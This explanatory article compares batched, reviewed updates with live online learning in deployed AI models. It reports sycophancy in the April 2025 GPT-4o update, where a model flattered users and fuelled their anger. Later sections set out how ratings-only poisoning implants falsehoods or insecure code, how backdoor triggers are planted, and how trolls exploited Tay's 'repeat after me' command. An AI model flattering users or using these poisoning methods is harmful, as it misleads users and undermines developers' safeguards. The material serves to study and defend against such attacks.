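# Batched, delayed and human-reviewed updates versus live online learning in deployed AI models

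## How a released model can learn from its users

Companies that run chatbots, coding assistants and recommendation feeds collect feedback from users, and many use it to change the underlying model. In live learning, also called online learning, the deployed model changes as interactions arrive. In a batched update, the developer pools feedback from many users, trains a new version of the model on it, and replaces the old one. The large public chatbots use batched updates, while recommendation and advertising systems have used nearly live learning for years. The choice between them largely determines how much time anyone has to notice bad feedback before it alters the model's output for other users.

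Either kind of update changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A toy spam filter might have a single weight for the word "prize". At a value of 2, the filter throws out every message containing the word. If users keep rescuing letters about school prize days, training lowers the value to 0.5 and the letters get through. A language model has billions of weights, and hardly any has such a clear function, so nobody can simply correct a bad habit by editing them by hand. A checkpoint is one saved, fixed version of all the weights. For instance, OpenAI's label GPT-4-0613 refers to one particular version of GPT-4. Between releases, a chatbot's weights don't change. Telling it that it did a good job has no effect on them, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalistic introduction to the subject.

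### From conversation to release

A user asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe, gets one with bacon in it, and replies that the dish should be vegan. Whether the model can be trained on that reply depends first on whether the reply is logged and on the user's settings. According to the March 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. It excludes temporary chats and, by default, business customers' data. If a user who has opted out gives a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule. Anthropic stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's identity before using it. Users can therefore help select the training data by choosing which responses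 to rate.

Next the developer has to turn the exchange into a signal that training can use. A rating needs little conversion, and users' behaviour can also serve as a signal. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the makers of the code editor Cursor track whether an edit by their coding model, Composer, stays in the user's files and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. The vegan reply is harder to use, because the judgement is part of an ordinary sentence. For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) read 223 conversations with chatbots and found remarks of this sort in 77 of them. Of the 101 remarks, 37 repeated or rephrased the request, 31 told the model that it was wrong, 24 asked for clarification and only 9 expressed approval. The group also used an open language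 model of the time to find the remarks automatically. It marked 134 passages and was right about 58, so it missed over two-fifths of the real remarks, and more than half of what it marked was something else.

The next step is to select which feedback should change the model. The vegan reply is honest and clear, but it shouldn't be applied to everyone else who wants a pasta recipe. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), the source of that example, used a language model to sort critical remarks by whether they should apply to all future users with the same question. The language model kept 47.9% of the remarks and filtered out the rest. A human annotator who checked 165 of these decisions agreed with 86.1% of them.

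Researchers disagree about how much the usable remarks help. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the content of users' complaints to write better training answers, and the resulting models improved on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and her colleagues replied in 2026 that the scoring is partly at fault. They asked models to revise poor answers with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, including the complaint raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for the stronger model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. Yet when only the revision made with the complaint had solved the problem, an AI judge picked that revision just 34% of the time for the stronger model and 54% for the small one. Human annotators, however, agreed only weakly with the automatic measure of "resolved" on the real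 conversations. The models also read the complaint as text, with their weights unchanged, so the experiment shows that complaints contain information but not how well models can learn it through training.

Training is the step in which the selected feedback changes the weights. Preference tuning makes responses that people rated well more likely and those they rated badly less likely. For example, if a model opens half of its recipes with the ingredients and half with a paragraph about Tuscany, and users rate the Tuscany openings lower, the tuned model will open with the ingredients more often. Developers often do this by reinforcement learning, a more general procedure in which the model generates responses, each response is given a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward responses more likely.

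Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give an unusually clean example. Cursor's Tab model suggests code while a programmer types. Say its makers want it to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They can assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

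0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds 0.25. At a 40% chance the suggestion earns 0.15 on average; at 10% it loses 0.15, and silence pays better. Nobody writes the threshold into the model. It follows from the three rewards, and a careless choice of rewards would produce some other behaviour just as reliably. The real Tab reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion, and a chatbot's training mixes many more signals: whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

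Training produces a candidate checkpoint, which the developer can test before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested updates to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company ran the candidate on fixed sets of test questions, had experienced staff talk to it at length, and checked its safety. It then gave the candidate to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use before releasing it to everyone. If problems appear later, the developer can restore the earlier checkpoint, which is called rollback.

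### Weights and saved notes

If a user says they are vegan, the product can save a note that they eat no animal products, and the model can read it at the start of the next conversation. The user then gets better recipes without any change to the model's weights. Retrieval works the same way, except that the model reads a document or web page instead of a saved note. In ChatGPT, OpenAI offers separate settings for memory and model improvement.

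If a retrieved document contains harmful material, someone can delete the document, but if training has worked a harmful pattern into the weights, there is no reliable way to remove only that pattern. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) makes this comparison. A developer who has kept the old checkpoint can return to it, but this discards everything the model has learned since, good and bad. Deletion by the user has a similar limit. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep a deleted conversation out of future training, but the promise does not extend to a model that has already trained on it. A planted note among a user's saved notes can also mislead a model, but such problems usually affect one user at a time.

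### How often the weights change

At one extreme, the model's weights change after every interaction. Almost no production system goes that far, and the idea has had a bad reputation for public chatbots since 2016, when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch.

Recommendation systems come closest to live online learning. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes a system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built for tasks such as ranking short videos and ads. The system trains on clicks and likes as they arrive and sends the updated entries for the users and items involved to the serving machines within minutes. It sends the weights that all users share once a day. To measure the effect of update frequency, the team trained a model on five days of public ad-click data, then fed it the next two days in slices. Their score was the chance, in per cent, that the model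 ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. The score was about 79.4 without further updates, 79.66 with updates every five hours, 79.78 with hourly updates and 79.80 with updates every half hour. Most of the gain came from the change from no updates to updates every five hours. The gain looked larger on live traffic, where the continuously trained version of an ad model beat the batch-trained version by 14 to 18% on the same measure over one week.

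Newer systems update at a similar pace. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising model built for the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The model serves over 400 million users, and its serving machines receive updated weights in real time. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) proposes combining small local adjustments within the hour, a full synchronisation every hour, and complete retraining over days or weeks. Models in this field perform worse when they are not updated. In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026), a six-month-old checkpoint lost 3.40 points of its gain.

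Most products built on language models update more slowly, though Cursor's cycles take about two hours for Tab and five for Composer. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT, or one every two to three months. Some models are never updated. If a company downloads an open model and runs the same file for three years, the model learns nothing from its users in that time.

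An advertising system can tolerate frequent updates for reasons that don't apply to a chatbot. It only ranks ads that already exist. After a bad update, some people see ads that bore them and don't click, which helps correct the next update. A language model writes new sentences that nobody has checked, and a bad update can make it confidently give wrong medical advice. The user may then thank it, so the feedback doesn't correct the error. A recommender also stores much of what it learns in separate entries for each user or item, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of losing some of them. Monolith calculates that with 1,000 machines, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, one machine fails about every ten days and loses a day's feedback from about 15,000 of 15 million users, a loss the paper accepts. A language model stores what it learns from all users in the same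 weights, which also hold its training to refuse dangerous requests.

Rankings can also do harm by pushing a vicious video to millions of people, but only if someone has already made the video. The ByteDance team also argued that language models need fast updates less than recommenders do, because language hardly changes over centuries while a user's interests can change within a minute. This is true of grammar but less so of the subjects people ask about. For example, a coding assistant trained in January has no information about a software library released in March.

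### Four separate choices

Choosing between "live" and "batched" updates involves several decisions: how much feedback to pool, how long to hold it before training, who or what reviews it or the resulting model, and how many users the change reaches. A developer can vary each of these independently. Pooling feedback reduces the influence of a single vote but does not check it, and a month's delay gives no protection if nobody reviews the data in the meantime. Monolith has a second, batched route into training, on which data accumulate in storage before use, but its published design contains no human review. Composer updates fast, but each update still has to pass a set of tests.

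| System | Feedback pooled | Wait | Review | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolith, live route | Small batches from a continuous stream | Minutes for user and item entries, a day for shared weights | None in the published design | Everyone the model serves |
| Monolith, stored route | Whatever has built up in storage | Until there is enough | None in the published design | Everyone the model serves |
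| Composer | Billions of tokens (word fragments) | Hours | Automatic test suites | Users of Cursor's "Auto" setting |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Not public | Not public | Test questions, staff trials, safety checks | A small number of users, then everyone |

An update can also be limited to a single customer. Cursor's developers are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If one of these versions learned bad behaviour from its users, only that organisation would be affected, but fewer people would be giving feedback that could outweigh it.

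### Poisoning, manipulation and honest mistakes

Data poisoning means placing examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Someone can do this without using the product, by publishing web pages that a developer later collects. In coordinated manipulation, one person or a group uses many accounts to push the model in a chosen direction through user feedback. For example, five hundred accounts might give a thumbs-up to every answer that recommends one brand of painkiller. This becomes data poisoning once a developer trains on those ratings.

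User feedback can teach a model bad behaviour even without an organised campaign. In two large collections of real conversations, Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than requests picked at random. When they read the cases, they saw that users tended to praise a model for going along with an improper request. Some of these users were using praise to try to talk the model out of its restrictions, but they were working on their own conversations, and nothing suggests that they had coordinated. Their accounts were real, so a search for fake accounts would not have found them.

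The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a purer case of a model learning from its users. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which reflect whether they liked an answer, as a further reward signal, alongside several other changes. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. The company had written earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

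The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how live learning could weaken a model's refusals. When the model refuses a request, the user objects that he is a security professional, which is often true. If training rewards user satisfaction, the model complies a little sooner each time, and after thousands of truthful objections it also complies when the user is lying.

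## Why public chatbots stopped learning live

The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude had no live learning to give up, though people usually begin explaining why chatbots don't learn from their users on the spot with the story of Microsoft's Tay. In that story, Tay learned from conversation, trolls got it to express Nazi views within a day, and the industry gave up live learning. Reporters documented the trolling and Tay's withdrawal at the time, but Microsoft never published how Tay learned.

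### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The bot wrote in the slang of a teenage girl and was aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft already ran a popular chatbot in China, XiaoIce, and wanted to see whether the idea would work in a very different culture. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company had built in "a lot of filtering", run studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested the bot. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* reported, citing the bot's web page, that Tay's makers had used public data and material from a staff that included improvisational comedians.

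The most detailed timeline of what followed comes from Exploring Possibility Space (2016), the blog of an outside analyst who searched tweets and forum threads but had no access to Tay's code. At 11:00, users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where trolling was common, opened a thread about Tay. For almost six hours they sent the bot abuse more or less at random. This amused them but, in the analyst's judgement, did the bot no lasting damage. At about 16:50 a user stumbled on a command, "repeat after me", that made Tay post whatever came next. Five minutes later another user posted instructions on 4chan, and from then on anyone could have Tay publish a tweet they had written.

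Tay sent over 96,000 tweets and gained more than 50,000 followers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Its last post said that "humans need sleep now", as AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) reported. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, so Tay averaged about 100 tweets a minute, far too many for anyone to read before they went out. Staff spent hours deleting the worst of them.

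Over the next two days, Microsoft's explanation shifted from Tay's learning to the misuse of a weak point. On 24 March the company told Business Insider, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted by Ingram, 2016, in Fortune). In an email to BuzzFeed News, quoted in Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), a spokesperson instead described a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised. He wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay", which he didn't name, and that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". An outsider can't tell whether the company had found out more or had only chosen its words more carefully.

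Tay came back online on 30 March because staff had "inadvertently activated" it during testing, according to a Microsoft spokesperson quoted in The Daily Dot's *Microsoft reactivates Twitter bot 'Tay', and it promptly tweets about smoking weed* (2016). Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, wrote that the bot was stuck in a loop, rapidly tweeting at itself and several other accounts. It sent hundreds of users the message "You are too fast, please take a rest", according to NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter*, and Microsoft made the account private the same morning. If Microsoft's explanation is right, this was a release mistake that could also happen with a model whose weights are fixed.

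### How much Tay learned

The usual story is that the trolls' messages changed Tay, so that it went beyond repeating things on command and later produced similar abuse for people who hadn't asked for it. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) presents this as fact, as do reference works for security specialists. *Case Studies Page*, a list of attacks on machine-learning systems, states that the attackers poisoned Tay's training data, but it cites only Microsoft's apology, which contains nothing about training data. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, a copy of a case record from the research organisation MITRE, states that the attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset towards racist language.

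Exploring Possibility Space also claimed at first that the repeated phrases had entered Tay's language system, where the bot could reuse and remix them. It withdrew the claim in an update to the same post after a search found no later uses. As far as the analyst could see, Tay repeated each text once, and the trolls spread it with retweets and screenshots.

Tay's "repeat after me" command doesn't account for all of its offensive replies. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) cites this as a reply the command can't explain. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* gives another example, in which Tay was asked whether the Holocaust happened and replied "It was made up" with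 a clapping emoji.

IEEE Spectrum treats the Gervais reply as proof that Tay had learned from the trolls. The analyst read it as a routine error by a program that strings together words that often occur together. Either is possible, because Tay had started from public text, which contains many mentions of Hitler and some Holocaust denial. To settle the matter, someone would have to ask a copy of Tay saved before the launch the same questions many times and see whether it gave such answers less often. Microsoft has published no such comparison. It also deleted the offensive tweets, and the surviving screenshots often leave out the message Tay was answering.

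Tay could also have "learned" without any change to its weights. On launch day, one of its developers told BuzzFeed that the bot would get smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you", a remark Walker (2016) quoted in the magazine Reason. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record a user's conversations to tailor its speech to that person. Saved notes about each user would make this possible without live learning. In that case, a troll would mostly have spoiled his own conversations. One commenter on the analyst's blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version, insisted that Tay was a search engine. Nobody has confirmed this claim or the commenter's identity.

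The danger is real all the same, and the analyst quotes a better example of it. A hobby programmer's chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after going online, and the programmer traced the change through the logs to one vitriolic person. The programmer left the bot running to see whether the behavior would fade. After a few months of other conversations, it was much less racist but still had lapses. This is only an anecdote from an online forum, but the programmer had logs to check the cause.

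### The chatbots that came later

Some earlier chatbots learned from everyone who talked to them. Cleverbot, online since 2008, saves what people type and answers a new message by looking up how a human once replied to something similar. One visitor's joke can therefore turn up in another visitor's conversation. Cleverbot's owner can delete the joke, because the program stores it as a separate entry.

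Developers of large language models update them in batches instead. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the stages as preparing data, pre-training (in which the model learns to predict text), post-training (which turns it into an assistant), and then evaluation and improvement after deployment. In practice, improvement after deployment means batched updates, not live learning. The same is true of OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it". Meta's BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot opened to the public in 2022 to gather feedback, was also meant to improve through later rounds of training.

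Loizos (2025) reported in *Anthropic users face a new choice* that Anthropic had not used consumer chats for training before it changed its policy that year. So for its first two years as a public product, Claude did not learn from ordinary users' conversations, either live or in batches.

Microsoft didn't give up on learning from the public. In his apology, Lee argued that developers can only get AI right by trying it out repeatedly with many people, often in public. Tay's successor, Zo, ran on social networks from 2016 to 2019 and had a cruder protection. Microsoft designed it to shut down conversations about politics and religion. If a user persisted, Zo wrote "im better than u bye" and left the conversation.

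We can only guess how much Tay influenced the developers of later models. Computing requirements are at least as plausible an explanation for why public chatbots stopped learning live. Training a large model takes far more computing power and memory than answering a question with it, so a developer has good reason to separate the two jobs even if every user is honest.

### Reasons for keeping the weights fixed

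Developers have written much less about why they keep a model's weights fixed between updates than about which conversations they train on. Most of the reasons people give are inferences from what the companies do, occasionally supported by a company's statement about a related problem.

Manipulation is the reason Microsoft came closest to stating. Lee promised to bring Tay back only when the company could "better anticipate malicious intent". He was explaining the withdrawal of one bot, but outsiders have extended the explanation to fixed weights in general. Their argument is sound, though it may not be the whole explanation. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that poisoning takes place in the training phase. With live learning, that phase never ends and every user takes part in it. With fixed weights, a user who talks a model into something nasty affects only that conversation, unless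 the developer later selects it for training.

User feedback is also ambiguous. Suppose a model correctly gives 17 × 6 as 102, and the user replies, "No, it's 112." A model that learns live from complaints without checking them will unlearn a right answer. If developers hold the complaint for a later update, they can check it with a calculator first. OpenAI acknowledged the limits of short-term feedback after the GPT-4o sycophancy update, but it wasn't explaining why ChatGPT doesn't learn live, so that connection is again an outsider's inference.

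The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an outside research group, is mainly concerned with testing. A test result describes the checkpoint that was tested. If experienced staff need a week to try out a model and its weights change every hour, the model will have changed 168 times by the time they write up their findings. Most of those changes will be tiny, but the staff can't tell which ones aren't. OpenAI tests a candidate before release, which requires the candidate's weights to stay the same during testing, though the company hasn't given this as its reason for fixed weights.

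Training on new material can also damage earlier skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have studied it in neural networks since the late 1980s. The toy spam filter from the previous section shows how it happens. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and bins the message if the total is 2 or more. "Prize" has a weight of 2 and "free" a weight of 1. A scam offering a "free prize" scores 3 and is binned, but so is a letter about the school prize day, which scores 2. Users take the school letters out of the bin, and training lowers the weight of "prize" to 0.5. The letters now get through, but so does the scam, which scores 1.5, although nobody gave any feedback about scams.

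A developer who trains in batches can mix old examples with the new ones. With some old scams in the batch, training could also raise "free" to 1.5. The scam would then score 2 and go back in the bin, while the school letter would still get through at 0.5. A live learner could in principle train on old examples too, but it would have to do so constantly, and someone would have to notice which skills it was losing. Researchers, rather than companies, have cited forgetting as a reason to keep weights fixed.

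Developers have published more about privacy. Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Its *How do you use personal data in model training?* warns that people's rights to object or to have data deleted are limited, and that acting on such requests is complex for training data. What happens before training therefore matters. If a lawyer pastes in a client's letter at ten o'clock and deletes the conversation at five past, a batched process can still leave the letter out, whereas a live learner may already have used it. Software could strip out names within seconds, but it couldn't predict the deletion. The companies present these steps as privacy protection, and the idea that they also favour fixed weights is an inference.

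Finally, engineers need to reproduce a fault before they can explain it. The Washington Post found that Tay had posted two completely different opinions about Caitlyn Jenner. With a saved checkpoint, an engineer could ask the bot about her a hundred times and see whether it had always given mixed answers. If the weights had changed between the two posts and nobody had kept copies, that test would be impossible. This argument also comes from outsiders, though OpenAI has long let software companies build products on dated checkpoints such as GPT-4-0613, whose behaviour doesn't change.

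These are reasons to pause between conversation and release, but none of them determines how long the pause should be. A developer with good automatic tests might need a few hours, as Cursor does, while the lawyer might want a month.

### How conversations still reach the training data

OpenAI can still train on consumers' conversations, including the images and files in them, though the pause is easy to mistake for a promise not to. ChatGPT users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone". According to guidance for students and staff at BYU, a university in Utah, this keeps new conversations out of training, so it is best to do it before typing in anything private. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves it, it becomes an ordinary chat, subject to the usual settings.

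Anthropic announced its present policy in August 2025. Loizos reported at the time that existing users had until 28 September to decide whether to allow training on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if they allow it and for 30 days if they don't. It doesn't train on incognito chats, even if the user has allowed training on other chats and sessions. When a user rates a response, Anthropic stores the conversation without the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied that content into the chat.

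Google and Meta also train on conversations with their assistants. Under its 2025 terms, Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default and let users change the period or turn the history off. It kept human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Meta announced that year that it would train on European users' questions to Meta AI and on adults' public posts, and it offered a form that users could fill in to object.

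Storing conversations for a long time helps developers defend a model. If a developer discovers in June that a group of accounts has been praising bad answers since January, it can search the stored conversations for the rest of the campaign. But Anthropic unlinks feedback from the user's identity, which protects the user and also makes it harder to see that five hundred ratings came from the same few people. A check for this has to run before the unlinking or rely on something other than the user's identity.

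### What fixed weights cost

A model with fixed weights has no built-in information about events after its training data end. Web search fills many of the gaps, provided that the model searches when it should. Search helps less when a task requires a skill rather than a fact. A coding assistant can read the manual for a new software library, but it has to read it again in every conversation and doesn't improve with practice.

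A chatbot that doesn't learn live can repeat a mistake until its next update. If a nurse corrects a wrong dosage, the correction helps only her, and the next nurse who asks gets the same wrong dosage. Suppose a chatbot handles ten million conversations a day and makes this error in one of every 100,000, or 100 times a day. If the next checkpoint is ten weeks away, which is about how often OpenAI updated GPT-4o, 7,000 people would get the wrong dosage before it was fixed, even if the first of them reported it.

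Developers can act sooner, without changing the weights, by editing the model's standing instructions or adding a filter. Microsoft seems to have done something like this during Tay's single day online. After some users tried persistently to win the bot over to Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video game world, Tay began answering questions about it with near-identical statements that all genders are equal. The Washington Post took these as a sign that staff had intervened. Such fixes are quick to make and easy to undo, but they cover only problems somebody has anticipated, and they tend to be blunt. Zo, for example, refused to discuss religion with curious teenagers as well as trolls.

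Researchers who want models to learn on the job regard these drawbacks as a central weakness of current systems. Faster batch updates would reduce them without live learning. For public chatbots, nobody has published a measurement comparable to ByteDance's ad-click experiment, and improvement is also much harder to define.

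## How much bad feedback it takes, and what batching changes

If a hostile group submits 300 of the million ratings a chatbot collects in a month, it accounts for 0.03% of them. One might naturally expect pooling the ratings to make the group's influence negligible.

That is right when everyone rates the same thing. Suppose all one million ratings are of recipes that open with a paragraph about Tuscany, and 40% of honest users like them. Three hundred hostile thumbs-up raise the approval rate from 40% to about 40.02%, a change no developer would notice or need to notice. But real feedback covers many subjects, from pasta to tax law, and a hostile group can pick one that nobody else has rated, such as an animal that doesn't exist. The group's ratings are then 100% of those on that animal, even though they are still only 0.03% of the total.

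### An attack with prompts and ratings alone

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attack of this kind in *LLM Hypnosis*. In most earlier studies of poisoned ratings, the attacker could write both the question and the answer that went into the training data. In this study, the attacker could only do what an ordinary user can, which is write prompts and rate the answers, and couldn't write the answers or change the training data directly.

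This is a real restriction, because a thumbs-up can only strengthen something the model has already produced. The team invented an African animal called a wag, and no model will describe a wag's habits unprompted. The attacker therefore words the prompt so that the model is about equally likely to produce a false statement about wags and a true one, then rates the false statement up and the true one down. There would be nothing to reward if the model never produced the false statement, and almost nothing left for training to change if it always did. The prompt also has to resemble the question that other users will ask later, so that the training affects the answers they get.

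The team simulated a batched update with 2,000 training examples, 200 from the attacker and 1,800 from a public collection of ordinary preference data. The main model was Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The team trained it with KTO, a form of preference tuning that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer. They then asked the model, without the manipulative prompt, to choose between a true statement about wags and a false one. It chose the false statement 51% of the time, up from 5% before training, or 65% if the attacker had added the plain question ("What is a wag?") to the manipulative prompt.

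Random guessing between two options would score 50%. The weaker version of the attack therefore took the model from almost always rejecting the falsehood to choosing it about half the time, and the stronger version made it moderately favor the falsehood. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test stayed at about 60%, so a developer who relied on such a test would have seen nothing wrong.

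The team then tried false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. The untrained model already chose the false headline 34% of the time, and the standard attack raised this to 80.7%. To test dilution, the team varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary examples separately. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and hardly on their share. However, the experiment stopped well short of the million ratings in the opening example, so it doesn't show what would happen at that scale.

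### Choosing a falsehood and volunteering it

Users rarely ask a chatbot to pick between two prepared sentences. When the researchers asked open questions, the false claims about wags and the stock market mostly disappeared. They tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with between 10% and 40% of the examples poisoned. Even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. In a preliminary run, falsehoods appeared in 16% of the open answers, but 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, and an attacker who supplies half of all the feedback is not a small minority.

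Insecure code was easier to teach than a new animal. The attacker rewarded programs that switch off the check that a website is genuine, which lets an eavesdropper read or alter the data passing between the program and the site. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of its open answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write the code both ways, so the ratings only had to make the insecure version more likely, whereas teaching it a new animal means overriding everything it has learned about which animals exist. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single coding flaw.

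Part of the gap may come from the training. For the open questions, the team made each weight update one-fifth as large and went through the data three times instead of once, because stronger training made the model break down. Together, these changes give roughly 60% of the original training strength. But the insecure code still had an effect, so the gentler training can't explain the whole gap.

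The researchers also simulated an attacker with direct access to the training data by inserting complete pairs of questions and false answers, again as 10% of 2,000 examples. The model then chose the falsehood 97% of the time and repeated it in 93% of its open answers. Preference tuning can therefore implant a false claim that the model repeats in open answers, but submitting prompts and ratings is a weak way to do it.

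The attack was also much weaker under a second training method, DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. With the same 10% of poisoned data, the rate was 11% when the model had to choose and 5% in open answers. The paper is unclear about whether 11% is the final rate or the rise over the untrained model, but either is far below 51%. Hillel and colleagues call the effects under the two methods comparable, which overstates the similarity. One can safely conclude only that the attack isn't limited to KTO and that a developer's choice of method may matter a good deal.

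The team did not test any commercial developer's update process, but it did check whether a user could steer GPT-5, a far stronger model, into producing the false statements. GPT-5 produced them 43% of the time, so the first half of the attack, in which the user gets the model to give the answer to be rewarded, works on a frontier model of 2025. It is unknown whether the ratings would then have changed GPT-5, since OpenAI may well filter them out.

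The insecure code example matters more than the wag to someone designing an update process, because a coding assistant has many pairs of habits like this one, where both versions run but only one is safe. When a user accepts the unsafe version, the feedback looks the same as it would from any other satisfied user.

### Why honest feedback doesn't cancel hostile feedback

Training doesn't take one great average over the whole pool. It works through the pool in small groups, of 33 examples in the MIT experiment, and adjusts the weights after each group. Let *B* be the size of a group and *η* the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is. If each hostile example pushes the model towards the false claim by an amount *g*, then *n* hostile examples push it, in one pass through the pool, by about

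*η* × *n* × *g* / *B*.

The size of the pool doesn't appear in this formula. If the developer adds 10,000 honest examples, training takes about 300 more steps, but the hostile examples push as hard as before. The honest examples would have to push the other way to cancel them. Hillel and colleagues hypothesize that examples about pasta and tax law mostly push in unrelated directions, but they didn't measure the directions. The formula is also a simplification, because *g* shrinks as the model learns the claim.

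If the toy spam filter has a separate weight for the word "wag", a million ratings of messages without the word don't change that weight, and two hundred ratings of messages with it can set the weight to any value. In a language model, subjects share weights, so honest training does alter what the attacker has put there, but not in a way that reliably undoes it.

A larger pool does help in one case, when the developer trains on only a random sample of it. Suppose a developer collects a million ratings, 200 of them hostile, and trains on a random 10,000. About two hostile ratings will end up in the sample, and an attacker would need to submit 20,000 to get about 200 in. But sampling also discards 99% of the honest feedback. If only three nurses have reported a wrong dosage, all three reports will probably be discarded.

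### A near-constant number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their percentage, but it studied pre-training rather than learning from feedback. An attacker can poison pre-training data without an account, for instance through comments on web pages.

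The group, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, as is usual. The researchers tried to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, by mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger and then random gibberish.

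With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but 100 documents were not enough to do this. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest one, which gave it no extra protection.

The backdoor made the model produce gibberish when someone typed the trigger, which would annoy that person but go unnoticed by anyone else. It didn't make the model reveal secrets, give dangerous advice or learn false information. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training, before the model had learned to follow instructions or refuse requests.

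In a second set of experiments, closer to user feedback, Souly and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished assistant, and trained it further on example answers. The poisoned examples taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The researchers varied the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. These experiments extend the MIT result to ten times as much clean data, but they assume a stronger attacker who can write the training answers, as a dishonest contractor could but a user with a thumbs-up button can't.

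Other data doesn't dilute either group's attack, because nobody else's text contains the trigger and nobody else rates answers about wags. "Near-constant" means only that the number of examples needed doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. Some purposes can still take far more than 250 examples. In the MIT experiment, 2,000 weren't enough to make a model volunteer facts about wags.

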